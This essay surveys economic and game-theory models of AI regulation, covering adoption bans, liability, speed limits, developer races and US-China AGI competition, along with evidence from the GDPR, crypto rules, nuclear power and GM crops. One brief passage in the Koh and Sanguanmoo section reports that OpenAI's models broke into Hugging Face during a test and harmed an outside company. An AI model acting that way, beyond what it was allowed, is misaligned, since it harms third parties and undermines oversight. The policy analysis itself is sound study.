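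A temporary ban can correct the order in which sectors adopt a new technology. Sectors that could do little harm are free to adopt it when they choose, while the most dangerous ones must wait until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that, if sectors differ only in the harm they could do, some such ban always improves on having no rule. They find that combining the ban with a uniform tax generally works better still. They call the ban a "regulatory sandbox", although that term usually means a scheme for testing products under supervision. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, lets most high-risk uses go ahead once they meet its conditions, without waiting for evidence about AI in general.

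### Learning by use

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes that people discover harm only by using the technology. Waiting may then teach them very little, which can reverse the advice to slow adoption.

In Gans's two-period model, AI brings a benefit in each period, but if it is harmful, the damage is greater than the benefit. The more widely people use AI in the first period, the more likely they are to notice any harm before the second, and if everyone uses it, they are certain to find out whether it is harmful. Suppose the benefit is 1 per period, the damage is 4, and the second period counts 0.9 times as much as the first. If people could learn nothing from using AI, society should adopt it only if the probability of harm were below 25 percent.

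Now suppose the probability is 30 percent. Adopting AI everywhere loses 0.2 on average in the first period (1 − 0.3 × 4), but it reveals whether AI is safe. There is a 70 percent chance that it is, in which case society gains 1 in the second period. That chance is worth 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 today, so the expected total gain is 0.43, and society should adopt AI to learn whether it is safe.

This assumes that society can give up AI if the news is bad. If it cannot, a wide trial is much riskier. The table uses the same numbers to show how much of the economy should adopt AI in the first period.

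| Probability that AI is harmful | No way to learn | Learning by use, can switch back | Learning by use, cannot switch back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | All | All | About 69% |
| 27% | None | All | About 45% |
| 30% | None | All | None |

The row for 27 percent shows that learning by use can justify a large trial even when harm is fairly likely and nobody can undo the decision. At 20 percent, the motive to learn slows adoption instead, because society can hold back part of the economy until it knows more.

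Gans calls the alternative, finding harm through laboratory tests, "lab learning". Gans agrees with Acemoglu and Lensman that an optimistic society should delay adoption if it can find harm this way but cannot reverse adoption. Laboratory tests work well for medicines and most physical products. Gans expects them to work less well where the harm depends on how people respond. For instance, a short trial in schools might detect that AI makes pupils less motivated, but not detect the benefit of personal tutoring over several years.

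The case for speed also assumes that a government can still change course after the first period, as it could after the harms Gans has in mind, such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks. The case does not extend to extinction, which would leave nobody to use what was learned.

### Liability against bans

Regulation can also change which technology scientists try to improve. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) models two competing designs, A and B, that improve in steps. Suppose each step adds 10 to a design's value and a harmful design does damage of 15. A harmful design is worth 10 − 15 = −5 after one step, so nobody should use it, but it is worth 20 − 15 = 5 after two steps.

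If people discover that A is harmful, it may be better to put more scientists on A, so that its benefits come to outweigh its harm, than to move them to B, especially if B is fairly likely to be harmful too. Gans calls this doubling down. It makes sense only because he assumes that improving a design does not make it more dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman assume the opposite. For AI misuse, I would guess that their assumption is closer to the truth, since a more capable model gives a criminal more help.

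Gans then compares four rules for a design that people already know is harmful. A ban on research does worst, because companies go on using the existing version. A ban on adoption stops that use and also ends research on the design, since nobody could sell the result. A tax equal to the damage is at least as good as the adoption ban, because it lets companies return to the design once it is worth using.

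Liability does at least as well as the tax. The tax applies only to the design with known dangers, so it pushes companies toward the design whose dangers are still uncertain. Under liability, companies must account for possible damages from either design.

This helps Weil's case for liability, but only for moderate harms, since companies cannot pay for the largest ones. Gans says the case for bans becomes stronger if the damage would exceed the value of even the improved design. Gans also concedes that it is optimistic to assume governments can impose liability at all.

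### When the developer knows more than the regulator

These models assume that the government and companies see the same evidence. In practice, a developer learns about its technology first, and a regulator may not even know what the developer is able to find out. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) therefore look for the rule with the best worst-case result across everything the developer might learn.

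The model's solution is an up-front fee for doing the research, no further tax as it advances, and a hard limit that the developer may not pass. Below the limit, nothing distorts the developer's response to bad news. The limit protects society from what the paper calls weak optimism. Suppose society gains 1 if a technology is safe and loses 10 if it is harmful, while the developer gains the same 1 but bears only 1 of the loss. Society should continue only if it is at least about 91 percent sure that the technology is safe, but the developer will continue at 50 percent. Without the limit, a developer that is 60 percent sure will keep going and may never learn enough to stop.

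Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that under many other rules, including a steady tax on research, the outcome for society can be arbitrarily bad. They compare their rule to the sandboxes in which many governments already let firms test products. The regulator should adjust the limit as its view of the danger changes, so the rule works better if the regulator has enough expertise to learn.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models learning by waiting and learning by use together. The developer can scale up its technology, which provides evidence but is irreversible, or wait, which also provides evidence but delays the benefits. In this model, the rule that performs best in the worst case is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator caps how far the technology may advance in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives.

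The argument assumes that the developer worries less about harm than society does. If even this developer chooses to go slower than the limit, it must have a good reason, and society benefits from its caution. If it wants to go faster, the limit holds it to the pace the regulator would choose. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, of all the rules with the same guarantee, this is the only one a regulator would never have a reason to abandon halfway.

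A regulator can't use their proof to work out where to set the limit. They think the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models was premature, because more powerful models have since done no significant harm and people have learned a great deal from them. That version of the paper is from June 2026, a month before OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The break-in weakens their argument that these models have done no significant harm, though one incident doesn't show that the letter was right.

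### How much risk is worth taking

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) examines how large a chance of extinction people should accept in return for economic growth, using a model that leaves out learning. In the model, society should keep using AI as long as the growth it brings, divided by the yearly risk of extinction, is greater than the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. For an average American, that value is about 6, since a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000.

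Suppose AI brings growth of 10 percent a year and a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction. The ratio is 10, so society should continue until people are rich enough for the value of life to rise from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly people tire of extra consumption. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, they should use AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value faster, so that well-being has a ceiling, they should stop after four and a half years and accept only a 4 percent chance. (Economists would say that the coefficient of risk aversion is 1 in the first case and 2 in the second.)

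With a yearly risk of 2 percent, the ratio is 5, which is already below 6, so society should shut AI down at once in both cases. Jones calls the 1 and 2 percent figures "completely made up".

Medicine is the main exception to this caution, because extra years of life do not lose their value the way extra consumption does. In slides from a talk, Jones (2025) reports that people with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 or 3 would accept a one-time risk of 2 percent or less in exchange for growth. If AI also halved death rates, even those with a coefficient of 3 would accept a risk of about 25 percent.

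Society can also pay to make AI safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the fact that American policymakers value a life at about $10 million. Avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person. If that risk is spread over two decades, it could justify spending 5 percent of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. Jones finds that spending at least 1 percent of GDP is justified in most scenarios, even if future generations are given no weight. An early draft of the paper compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

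The central unknown in Gan (2026), *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, is how well such spending works. Gan imagines a government that promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling of about 1 percent and to let no stage of AI development come more than 12 months late. The deadline is meant to keep a rival from catching up, though the model does not include the rival. The inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. It estimates that, at full speed, getting from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at almost everything would take 18 months and carry a 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

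To stay under the ceiling, the developer has to use safety research to cut the final system's risk by a factor of 57, or almost six halvings. This would take about 17 months even if all the developer's computing power went to safety. The deadline is 30 months, so no developer could meet both the ceiling and the deadline if safety research were less than about 57 percent as productive as assumed.

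Gan's solution is to do the safety research first and start the original development plan later. The developer's computing power quadruples every year, so a developer that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power to keep to the original pace, instead of half, and can use the rest for safety. The most cautious version lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 percent to 8 percent, but customers get no service for the first two years and lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, the version with the smallest loss to customers starts with seven and a half months of safety research and reduces that loss to 4.1 percent.

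### What nobody has measured

The economic models give different advice mostly because they use different values for a few quantities. One is the share of AI's harms that people can discover by testing and waiting rather than by using AI. Acemoglu and Lensman put this share at one extreme and Gans at the other, and neither had data. Researchers could start estimating it by listing the known dangerous behaviours of released AI models and checking whether the developer or the public found each one first. The Hugging Face break-in would be hard to classify, because it began in a test but harmed an outside company.

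How easily adoption can be reversed is also unknown. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that half of the sectors would be unable to reverse it, while Gans works out the two extreme cases. Nobody has established whether harm grows in proportion to capability, which determines whether faster progress calls for slower adoption and whether doubling down makes sense. Gan says that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces risk.

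Some inputs, such as the value of a life and the past growth rate of rich economies, rest on data, but those data describe the world before advanced AI. For AI's effect on growth, Acemoglu and Lensman had to rely on a consultancy's forecast of 0.6 to 3.6 percentage points a year.

Estimates of the probability of catastrophe rest only on opinion. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a survey of experts and forecasters in which the 25th and 75th percentile estimates differ by a factor of about 100. In Jones's model, doubling the probability is enough to cut the optimal period of AI use from 40 years to zero.

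## Game-theory models of regulation in an AI race

The economic models mostly leave out competition. A developer with a rival two months behind has to worry that it will lose the market if it slows down for safety. Game theory studies decisions like this, in which the result of each side's choice depends on what the other side does.

### How the race works

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) introduced the model that much of the later work extends. Two developers race to dominate some field with AI, and getting there takes a fixed number of development rounds. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions or skips them. Precautions cost money and take time, so an unsafe developer moves s times as fast as a safe one. If a project takes 12 months without precautions and 18 months with them, s is 1.5.

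The developers split the revenue from their existing products in every round, and the faster one gets more. The first to finish also wins a large prize, and developers that tie share it. If a developer always skips precautions, a disaster wipes out everything it has earned with probability p. In any round where a developer skips precautions, it may also be caught and lose that round's revenue.

The model follows a population of 100 developers who compete in pairs and tend to copy the strategy of whoever earns more, rather than work out the best one themselves. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start out safe and then copy their rival's previous move.

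In a short race, the prize is worth far more than the revenue along the way, so we can ignore the revenue and the cost of precautions. Suppose s is 1.5 and a safe winner earns 100 per round from the prize. An unsafe winner finishes in two-thirds the time, so it earns 150 per round if there is no disaster. Two safe developers tie and earn 50 each, while two unsafe ones earn 75 each before allowing for disaster. A safe developer facing an unsafe one earns nothing. The table shows average earnings per developer at three levels of risk.

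| Probability of disaster (p) | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Behaviour that spreads | Behaviour that pays best if all adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 60 | 120 | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 0.6 | 50 | 30 | 60 | Unsafe | Safe |
| 0.9 | 50 | 7.5 | 15 | Safe | Safe |

Developers as a group do better when all of them are safe if 50 is greater than 75 × (1 − p), which is true when p is above 0.33. In general, p must be above 1 − 1/s.

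Safe behaviour spreads by imitation only when the risk is higher than that. A developer that meets safe and unsafe rivals equally often has an average payoff of 25 if it is safe. If it is unsafe, its average payoff is 45 at p = 0.6 but only about 11 at p = 0.9. Safe behaviour has the higher average payoff when p is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 0.78.

A safety rule therefore helps only when p is between 0.33 and 0.78, a range that Han and colleagues call the dilemma zone. At p = 0.6, the rule raises average earnings from 30 to 50. At p = 0.9, developers already act safely without it. At p = 0.2, it lowers earnings from 60 to 50, because the time saved by skipping precautions outweighs the risk.

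Copying the rival's last move, which sustains cooperation in many repeated games, does not help in a short race. By the time the careful developer responds, its rival already has the head start it needs to win. Detection does not help either, because a developer that is caught loses only one round's revenue, which is small compared with the prize. A rule therefore has to take away the less careful developer's speed advantage.

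More competitors make the problem worse. With five developers instead of two, the upper threshold rises from 0.78 to 0.94, because it is more likely that an unsafe developer wins.

In a long race, the prize is so distant that developers care mainly about revenue. Speed no longer affects the thresholds, but detection does. In the model's main example, two safe developers earn 1 each per round after paying for precautions, and two unsafe ones earn 2 each if nobody ever detects them. The group does better with precautions only if p is above 0.5. A 50 percent chance of detection per round lowers that threshold to 0.33.

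Copying the rival's last move now works, because the retaliation lasts for almost the whole race. Without any detection, this strategy makes safety the norm once p is above 0.25. When p is between 0.25 and 0.5, developers are therefore more cautious than is good for their earnings, and Han and colleagues conclude that policymakers should encourage risk-taking in that range. This advice depends on the model's questionable assumption that a developer faces no risk of disaster if it turns unsafe only in retaliation. When they let a disaster wipe out the rival's earnings too, the range in which developers are too cautious disappears.

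### What happens when outsiders are harmed

The model measures social welfare by the developers' average earnings, so it leaves out harm to people outside the race, such as the patients of a hospital that loses its computers. If a disaster also hurts the other developer, the short-race thresholds don't change, because a safe developer facing an unsafe one would earn almost nothing anyway.

Harm to outsiders is easy to add to the model. Suppose a disaster also does outsiders h times as much damage as the prize is worth. The lower threshold becomes (1 − 1/s)/(1 + h). With s = 1.5, it falls from 0.33 to 0.17 if the damage equals the prize, and to 0.03 if the damage is ten times the prize. The upper threshold stays at 0.78, because the extra damage does not fall on developers. In the ten-times case, nearly all of the region where rules are undesirable in the original model becomes part of the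 dilemma zone. Benefits to users from getting the technology sooner would raise the lower threshold.

Liability could make developers pay for the damage, but only if they have insurance or other assets, because the disaster has already wiped out what they earned in the race.

Nobody has measured s or p for a real developer. *Both Eyes Open*, a 2023 paper by Bova, Di Stefano and Han, calls both highly uncertain. As an illustration for large language models, it uses a speed advantage (s) of around 4 and a risk (p) of around 50 percent. The dilemma zone for s = 4 runs from 0.75 to 0.92. A 50 percent risk falls below that range, so the model's result is an argument against rules, even though half of all unsafe races end in disaster. If outsiders suffered damage worth more than half the prize, the same numbers would fall inside the dilemma zone. The model is therefore weak grounds for opposing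 regulation unless the harm stays mostly with the developer.

The assumption that developers imitate each other is less of a problem. Bova and colleagues concede that large companies may plan ahead instead of copying their peers. But with s = 1.5 and p below about 0.67, skipping precautions has the higher payoff whatever the rival does, so developers that plan ahead would also skip them. When p is between 0.67 and 0.78, a single unsafe developer among safe ones would get a lower payoff than the others. If a rule had got everyone to take precautions, they might therefore keep taking them for some time after its repeal.

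### Penalties, rewards and promises

Governments usually do not know which zone they are in. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares penalties with rewards under this uncertainty. A safe developer penalises an unsafe rival by slowing it down, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it, and loses some speed itself. A safe developer rewards another safe developer by speeding it up, perhaps by sharing staff or knowledge.

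Penalties usually work better in the dilemma zone. Rewards beat them only if they slow the giver a lot and speed up the recipient by much more. But strong penalties that barely slow whoever imposes them also suppress risk-taking where p is low and risk-taking is beneficial in the model, while rewards do not. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when the risk is unknown, and penalties when it is clearly high, as with new aircraft and medical products. The case for rewards is weaker when harm to outsiders is large, because penalties then do damage in fewer situations.

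Another way to avoid punishing useful risk-taking is to punish only broken promises. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), developers can promise each other to develop AI safely, and the agreement takes effect only if both join. If one then breaks its promise, either the other developer or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. A developer that refuses to promise can take risks without punishment.

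Asking developers to promise precautions works because a refusal warns their rivals. Developers who are willing to promise skip precautions when a rival refuses to sign, so a reckless rival gains nothing from their caution. Developers who refuse to promise become the norm when risk is low, while those who keep their promises and punish cheats take over at intermediate risk. But if the penalty is too weak relative to the burden of imposing it, some developers sign and cheat.

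California's SB 53 similarly penalizes a large developer that breaks its own safety framework. But the law requires that developer to have a framework, and a fine of at most $1 million takes away none of the lead gained by cheating. Bova and colleagues also point out a more basic limit of purely voluntary agreements, which is that developers who make promises to each other have no reason to consider harm to anyone else.

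### Keeping private regulators vigilant

In a regulatory market, developers must buy the services of licensed private regulators. Such markets depend on keeping those regulators from becoming lenient. Bova and colleagues added private regulators to the race model. In their version, a good regulator has a 60 percent chance of catching an unsafe developer, and slows any it catches to half the speed of a safe one. A poor regulator catches no unsafe developers but saves 1 unit of cost. The government cannot directly tell good regulators from poor ones, but developers can see how much effort their regulator makes.

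Suppose the government pays regulators a bounty of 1.2 for each unsafe developer they catch, so that taxpayers pay only for results. Developers behave safely when they face a good regulator, so a good regulator catches nobody and loses 1, while a poor regulator breaks even. Regulators therefore stop investing in quality, and developers in the dilemma zone go back to skipping precautions.

The paper's alternative, "vigilant incentives", pays every regulator 1.2 but takes the payment back if the regulator misses an unsafe developer. A good regulator whose developers behave safely now earns 0.2, while a poor one loses its payment and earns nothing. In general, the payment has to exceed the extra cost of being a good regulator.

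Even this does not keep every regulator vigilant. If developers become safe out of habit, a poor regulator still receives the full 1.2 because there are no unsafe developers for it to miss. Standards then slip until some developers start taking risks again.

A government regulator with the same 60 percent detection rate would eliminate unsafe behaviour from the dilemma zone. The paper still finds the market better in most cases, because private regulators stop investing where they cannot deter risk-taking, whereas the government regulator keeps punishing it even where the risk is low. The market's advantage over government shrinks when outsiders suffer losses. If those losses reach, for example, 20 percent of what society gains from having AI sooner, regulatory markets become much more valuable, over-regulation soon stops being an important concern, and a strict government regulator would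 also look better.

The scheme also needs a government that can find what private regulators missed. In Europe, the EU's model evaluation unit, which has 36 staff, would have to do much of that work, so governments would still have to build their own expertise under a regulatory market.

### Races between states

A government can punish developers at home but has little power over their rivals abroad. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, have modeled the race between the United States and China to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work.

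*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose a normal pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that gets AGI first receives A, and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both suffer an expected loss c from accidents, misuse or war. If only one accelerates, the other still has a chance x of getting AGI first, where x is less than half.

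Accelerating alone raises a country's expected gain by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, the increase is 0.3 × 80 = 24. With c at 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both end up with 50 when they would have had 60 each at the normal pace.

If c is 40, accelerating alone gets a country only 44, so neither has a reason to break an agreement that gives each 60. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate should still do the same, since it would get 20 by accelerating and −4 by holding back. The countries now have a problem of trust, so each needs a way to verify what the other is doing. Katzke and Futerman (2024) think this describes the real race. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, racing toward it is extremely dangerous because it risks great-power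 conflict, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy.

Sarah Kreps argues the opposite in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), saying that faster development could make relations between the powers more stable. If she is right, c could be small, or acceleration could even bring a benefit.

The model can also run over many rounds, with AGI arriving at an unknown time. If each country has to commit to one pace, restraint becomes harder as AGI gets closer. In the example with c = 10, if there is a 5 percent chance of AGI in each round, restraint is stable when normal development brings at least 0.74 more per round in ordinary benefits than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 percent, the difference has to be at least 14.

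Root (2026), also writing for RAND, reaches a more pessimistic result in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. The analysis begins with a single decision in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each country's best choice is to sabotage the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated decisions and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Each addition makes the situation less stable. The result for repeated decisions is the opposite of that in Abraham and colleagues' model, where patient countries can sustain restraint by threatening to race later. Conditions for cooperation could appear only when Root includes accumulating dangers to both countries, such as misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of the technology.

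Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence that could bring stability, in which a country that tries to dominate AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. If they are right, a country that drops its safety rules to race ahead may not keep its lead.

### Does one country's restraint hand over the lead?

American politicians and companies often argue that competition with China is a reason to hold off on regulating AI. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". OpenAI told the US government in 2025 that China's Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". The argument is that rules slow development, China will not wait, and whoever leads in AI will gain military and economic power, so a country should win the race before it regulates.

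*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects these statements and finds a similar logic in Beijing, where regulators dropped blanket licensing from their draft rules on generative AI but kept security assessments. Abiri replies that the argument needs three premises, all false: that a lead lasts, that rules slow developers down substantially, and that winning the race without safeguards makes a country safer.

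Abiri's strongest evidence is against the first premise. On a popular chatbot ranking, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China and attracted nearly twelve times as much private investment. Abiri explains the narrowing by falling costs, openly released models and researchers changing employers.

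The short American lead shows that the United States could not get far ahead, but it also means that a fairly short delay caused by American rules could put China in front. Abiri's evidence therefore supports regulation only if a few months in second place do little lasting harm. That may be true of chatbots but not of AGI, which Abraham and colleagues define as a sharp break from existing AI.

On the second premise, Abiri argues that well-designed rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty, but much of the research concerns environmental regulation. On the third, Abiri warns that dropping safeguards would first expose a country to disinformation and cyberattacks, then make biological weapons easier to obtain, and eventually lead the country to deploy AGI that nobody can control. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) likewise treats resilience and risk management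 as part of a competitive national strategy.

RAND's model can show which payoffs would make each side right. In its basic form, the whole risk arises as soon as one country races, so a country facing a racing rival gains no safety by holding back and should always race. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a second racing country might add to the risk. If it does, holding back is better whenever the added risk exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B). The table uses invented numbers to show a country's best response to a rival that is already racing.

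| Situation | Extra value of coming first (A − B) | Chance of winning while holding back (x) | Gain from racing | Added risk from racing | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lead lasts and rules are slow | 80 | 20% | 24 | 10 | Race |
| The loser soon catches up | 20 | 20% | 6 | 10 | Hold back |
| Rules cost little time | 80 | 45% | 4 | 10 | Hold back |
| A second racer adds great danger | 80 | 20% | 24 | 30 | Hold back |

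With these numbers, Cruz and OpenAI's argument holds only if the lead lasts, the rules slow development and the added risk is small. Abiri rejects all three premises, though refuting one would be enough. All three could be true together, most plausibly for a rule that delays frontier training just before a decisive breakthrough. This is much less plausible for a duty to publish a safety framework or report an incident, which takes little time away from development.

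## What earlier rules did to innovation in other technologies

Whether a country loses a race by regulating depends partly on how much its rules slow developers down. Game theory can't be used to measure that slowdown, but the effects of older rules can at least suggest a range. The best-studied digital case is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in April 2016 and began to enforce on 25 May 2018. Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis, such as consent, to use a European's personal data, and must correct or delete the data on request. Fines can reach 4 percent of yearly revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher.

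### Money and products after the GDPR

Start-ups depend on venture capital, money that investors put into young companies in return for part ownership. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) studies 97,717 deals made between 2014 and 2019 and compares those that American investors led in Europe with those that European investors led in the United States.

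After enforcement began, American-led deals in Europe fell by 21 percent relative to the comparison group, and the money invested in them fell by 13 percent. European investors also seem to have made about 13 percent fewer deals at home, relative to American investors at home, but that estimate is borderline statistically significant. The law's adoption in 2016 had no detectable effect.

American-led deals fell by about 25 percent for start-ups that rely on data and 15 percent for the rest, which suggests that the GDPR caused at least part of the decline. The effect also weakened with time. Deals involving American investors were down by as much as 26 percent in the first ten months, but by only about 15 percent at the end of 2019. Uncertainty probably explains some of the early drop, because start-ups build on large platforms, many of which did not announce how they would comply until around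 the day enforcement began.

The comparison could understate or overstate the law's effect. The GDPR also covers American companies with European customers, so it burdened part of the comparison group too, which would make the estimate too small. If European investors moved their money to American start-ups to avoid the law, the estimate would be too large. In a revised version of the paper, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) use a triple difference, which also subtracts the change in industries less exposed to the law. This removes the effect of a general slump in European investment if the slump hit both kinds of industry equally. Funding rounds with American but no European investors still fell by 19 percent in the exposed European industries.

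Losses were much larger in Google's app store. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps from 2016 to 2019. Over a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new launches fell by 47 percent. Many of the apps that were never launched would have found users, since the number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell almost as much.

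This study has no clean comparison group, because the GDPR covers any app with European users. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google was removing old apps at the same time. Google had announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet a newer technical standard, and its store lost 116,654 apps in a single day almost two months before the GDPR began to apply. Apple's store, which was subject to the same law, lost only about a tenth of its apps over the following quarters and had already been shrinking.

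The GDPR did lead developers to drop some apps. In a 2019 survey of 650 German developers by Janßen and colleagues, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app that was already developed. These shares leave out developers who had quit altogether, so the full effect was probably larger. But because of Google's clean-up, it is impossible to tell how much of the one-third drop the law caused.

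The GDPR raised established firms' running costs only modestly. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare European firms with similar American ones. Two years after the law took effect, the European firms stored 26 percent less data and used 15 percent less computation. By the paper's estimate, the law made data 22 percent more expensive but raised total production costs by only 0.1 to 0.6 percent, because data is a small part of most firms' costs. Larger firms faced smaller increases in the cost of data. The estimate leaves out multinational companies and any effect on innovation.

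### Which kinds of research gained

*The impact of the EU General data protection regulation on product innovation* (Blind, Niebel and Rammer, 2023) uses a survey of German firms covering 2011 to 2020 to separate the law's effect on the amount of innovation from its effect on the direction of innovation. It compares firms whose managers said data protection rules had affected their innovation with similar firms whose managers said the rules had not.

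Total innovation output did not change significantly, but sales from improvements to existing products rose by 1.8 percentage points, while sales from radically new products fell by 0.9 points. Blind and colleagues think that the law made firms reorganize their data, which helped them improve what they already sold, while compliance took resources away from new products. The study's weak point is that managers sorted their own firms into the two groups, and a manager whose new product had failed may have been more inclined to blame the law.

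The most direct evidence on AI comes from patents. *Data-Biased Innovation* (Frey, Presidente and Andres, 2024) sorted AI patent applications from 57 countries by how much data each method needs. During the 2010s, inventors had moved strongly toward data-intensive methods. After the GDPR, applicants with more exposure to European markets filed more patents on data-saving methods and fewer on data-intensive ones. Gaskell's *How Has GDPR Affected AI Innovation?* quotes the shift for applicants based in the EU as a rise of 1.6 percentage points for data-saving patents and a fall of 1.5 points for data-intensive ones. Total AI patenting in the EU also appears to have fallen, and established companies became more dominant. A bachelor's thesis by Rydfors (2025) found no significant change in the number or type of AI patents, though a small study could easily miss a shift of this size.

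Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, argue that EU rules have not suppressed innovation. After the GDPR, patents in computer security and encryption grew by 23 percent in the EU and 47 percent in the United States. But Tomić and Dragičević treat patents with applicants from several countries or inventors from at least three as higher in quality, and these grew by 71 percent in the EU and 44 percent in the United States.

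Patents in the EU might have grown even faster without the law, so their growth does not show that it did no harm. Tomić and Dragičević also compared the EU with a weighted mix of the United States and Japan that had followed a similar path before 2018. After the GDPR, the EU's result was 4.6 percentage points lower than the mix's, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Their study covers the technologies that a privacy law is most likely to encourage, so it provides little evidence about the methods the law made more expensive.

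### When a rule attracts investors

EU rules for crypto-assets, by contrast, seem to have increased investment. The Markets in Crypto-AssetsRegulation requires crypto exchanges and similar businesses to get a licence, which is valid in every member state. *The impact of Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation on venture capital funding* (Soares, 2026) compared European start-ups covered by the law with start-ups in California, Hong Kong and Singapore from 2021 to mid-2025. The law raised quarterly venture funding by 7 to 9 percent. Late-stage funding rose by 14 to 17 percent, while early-stage funding did not change significantly.

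This is a master's thesis, so it deserves less weight than the larger GDPR studies. The comparison places also had rules. Singapore has licensed crypto businesses since 2020, and Hong Kong began requiring exchanges to be licensed in 2023. A few very large deals could also move the late-stage figures.

Legal certainty could still explain the pattern. Suppose a crypto exchange will be worth €100 million if it stays legal and nothing if governments ban it, and investors put the chance of a ban at 30 percent. They would then value it at €70 million. A €10 million licence that removes this risk would raise the value to €90 million, after subtracting the fee. A start-up worth €2 million could not afford the licence, so investors in very young companies would gain little.

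According to Tomić and Dragičević, firms invest with more confidence when they expect a rule to last, and a common standard lets them sell in a larger market. The GDPR offered less of this certainty. It added duties to businesses that were already legal, and it stated many of those duties as general principles that courts had yet to interpret. A licence for frontier models might attract investors if it settled what a developer may do, but a vague duty to be safe would probably have an effect closer to the GDPR's.

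### Nuclear power and genetically modified crops

Privacy law is too recent to show a rule's effects over several decades. Nuclear power is the usual example of a technology that regulation stopped. American developers need a federal licence for every reactor, and the requirements grew quickly in the 1970s. In 1971 a court ordered the regulator to review each plant's environmental effects in full. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the regulator required changes even to plants already under construction.

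Building costs rose steeply over the same period. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) compared seven countries and found much milder increases in most of the others. Costs fell in South Korea. Rising costs were therefore not inevitable, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of regulation, because South Korea also built the same designs repeatedly.

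In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) broke down the increase in American costs. More than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers, rather than from reactor hardware. Safety rules explained only part of the rise in the cost of containment buildings. But regulation may also cause some soft costs, since crews have to wait for inspections and redo work when requirements change.

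Weak demand is another explanation for the decline in reactor building. Electricity use grew more slowly after the oil crisis of 1973, and high interest rates made slow projects expensive. Utilities never finished any of the reactors they ordered between 1975 and 1978, the years just before the Three Mile Island accident. The rules that followed the accident therefore made an existing decline worse. American utilities went on building coal plants, whose air pollution kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does. A strict rule on one technology can increase total harm if it pushes customers toward a more dangerous substitute.

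The clearest change with genetically modified (GM) crops was in location. The EU has required approval before planting since the early 1990s. It approved almost no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004, and since 2015 it has let member states ban the cultivation of crops it has approved. In 2019 farmers worldwide planted about 190 million hectares of GM crops, according to ISAAA, a group that promotes them. Only about 112,000 of those hectares were in the EU, nearly all of them in Spain. The German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina in 2012.

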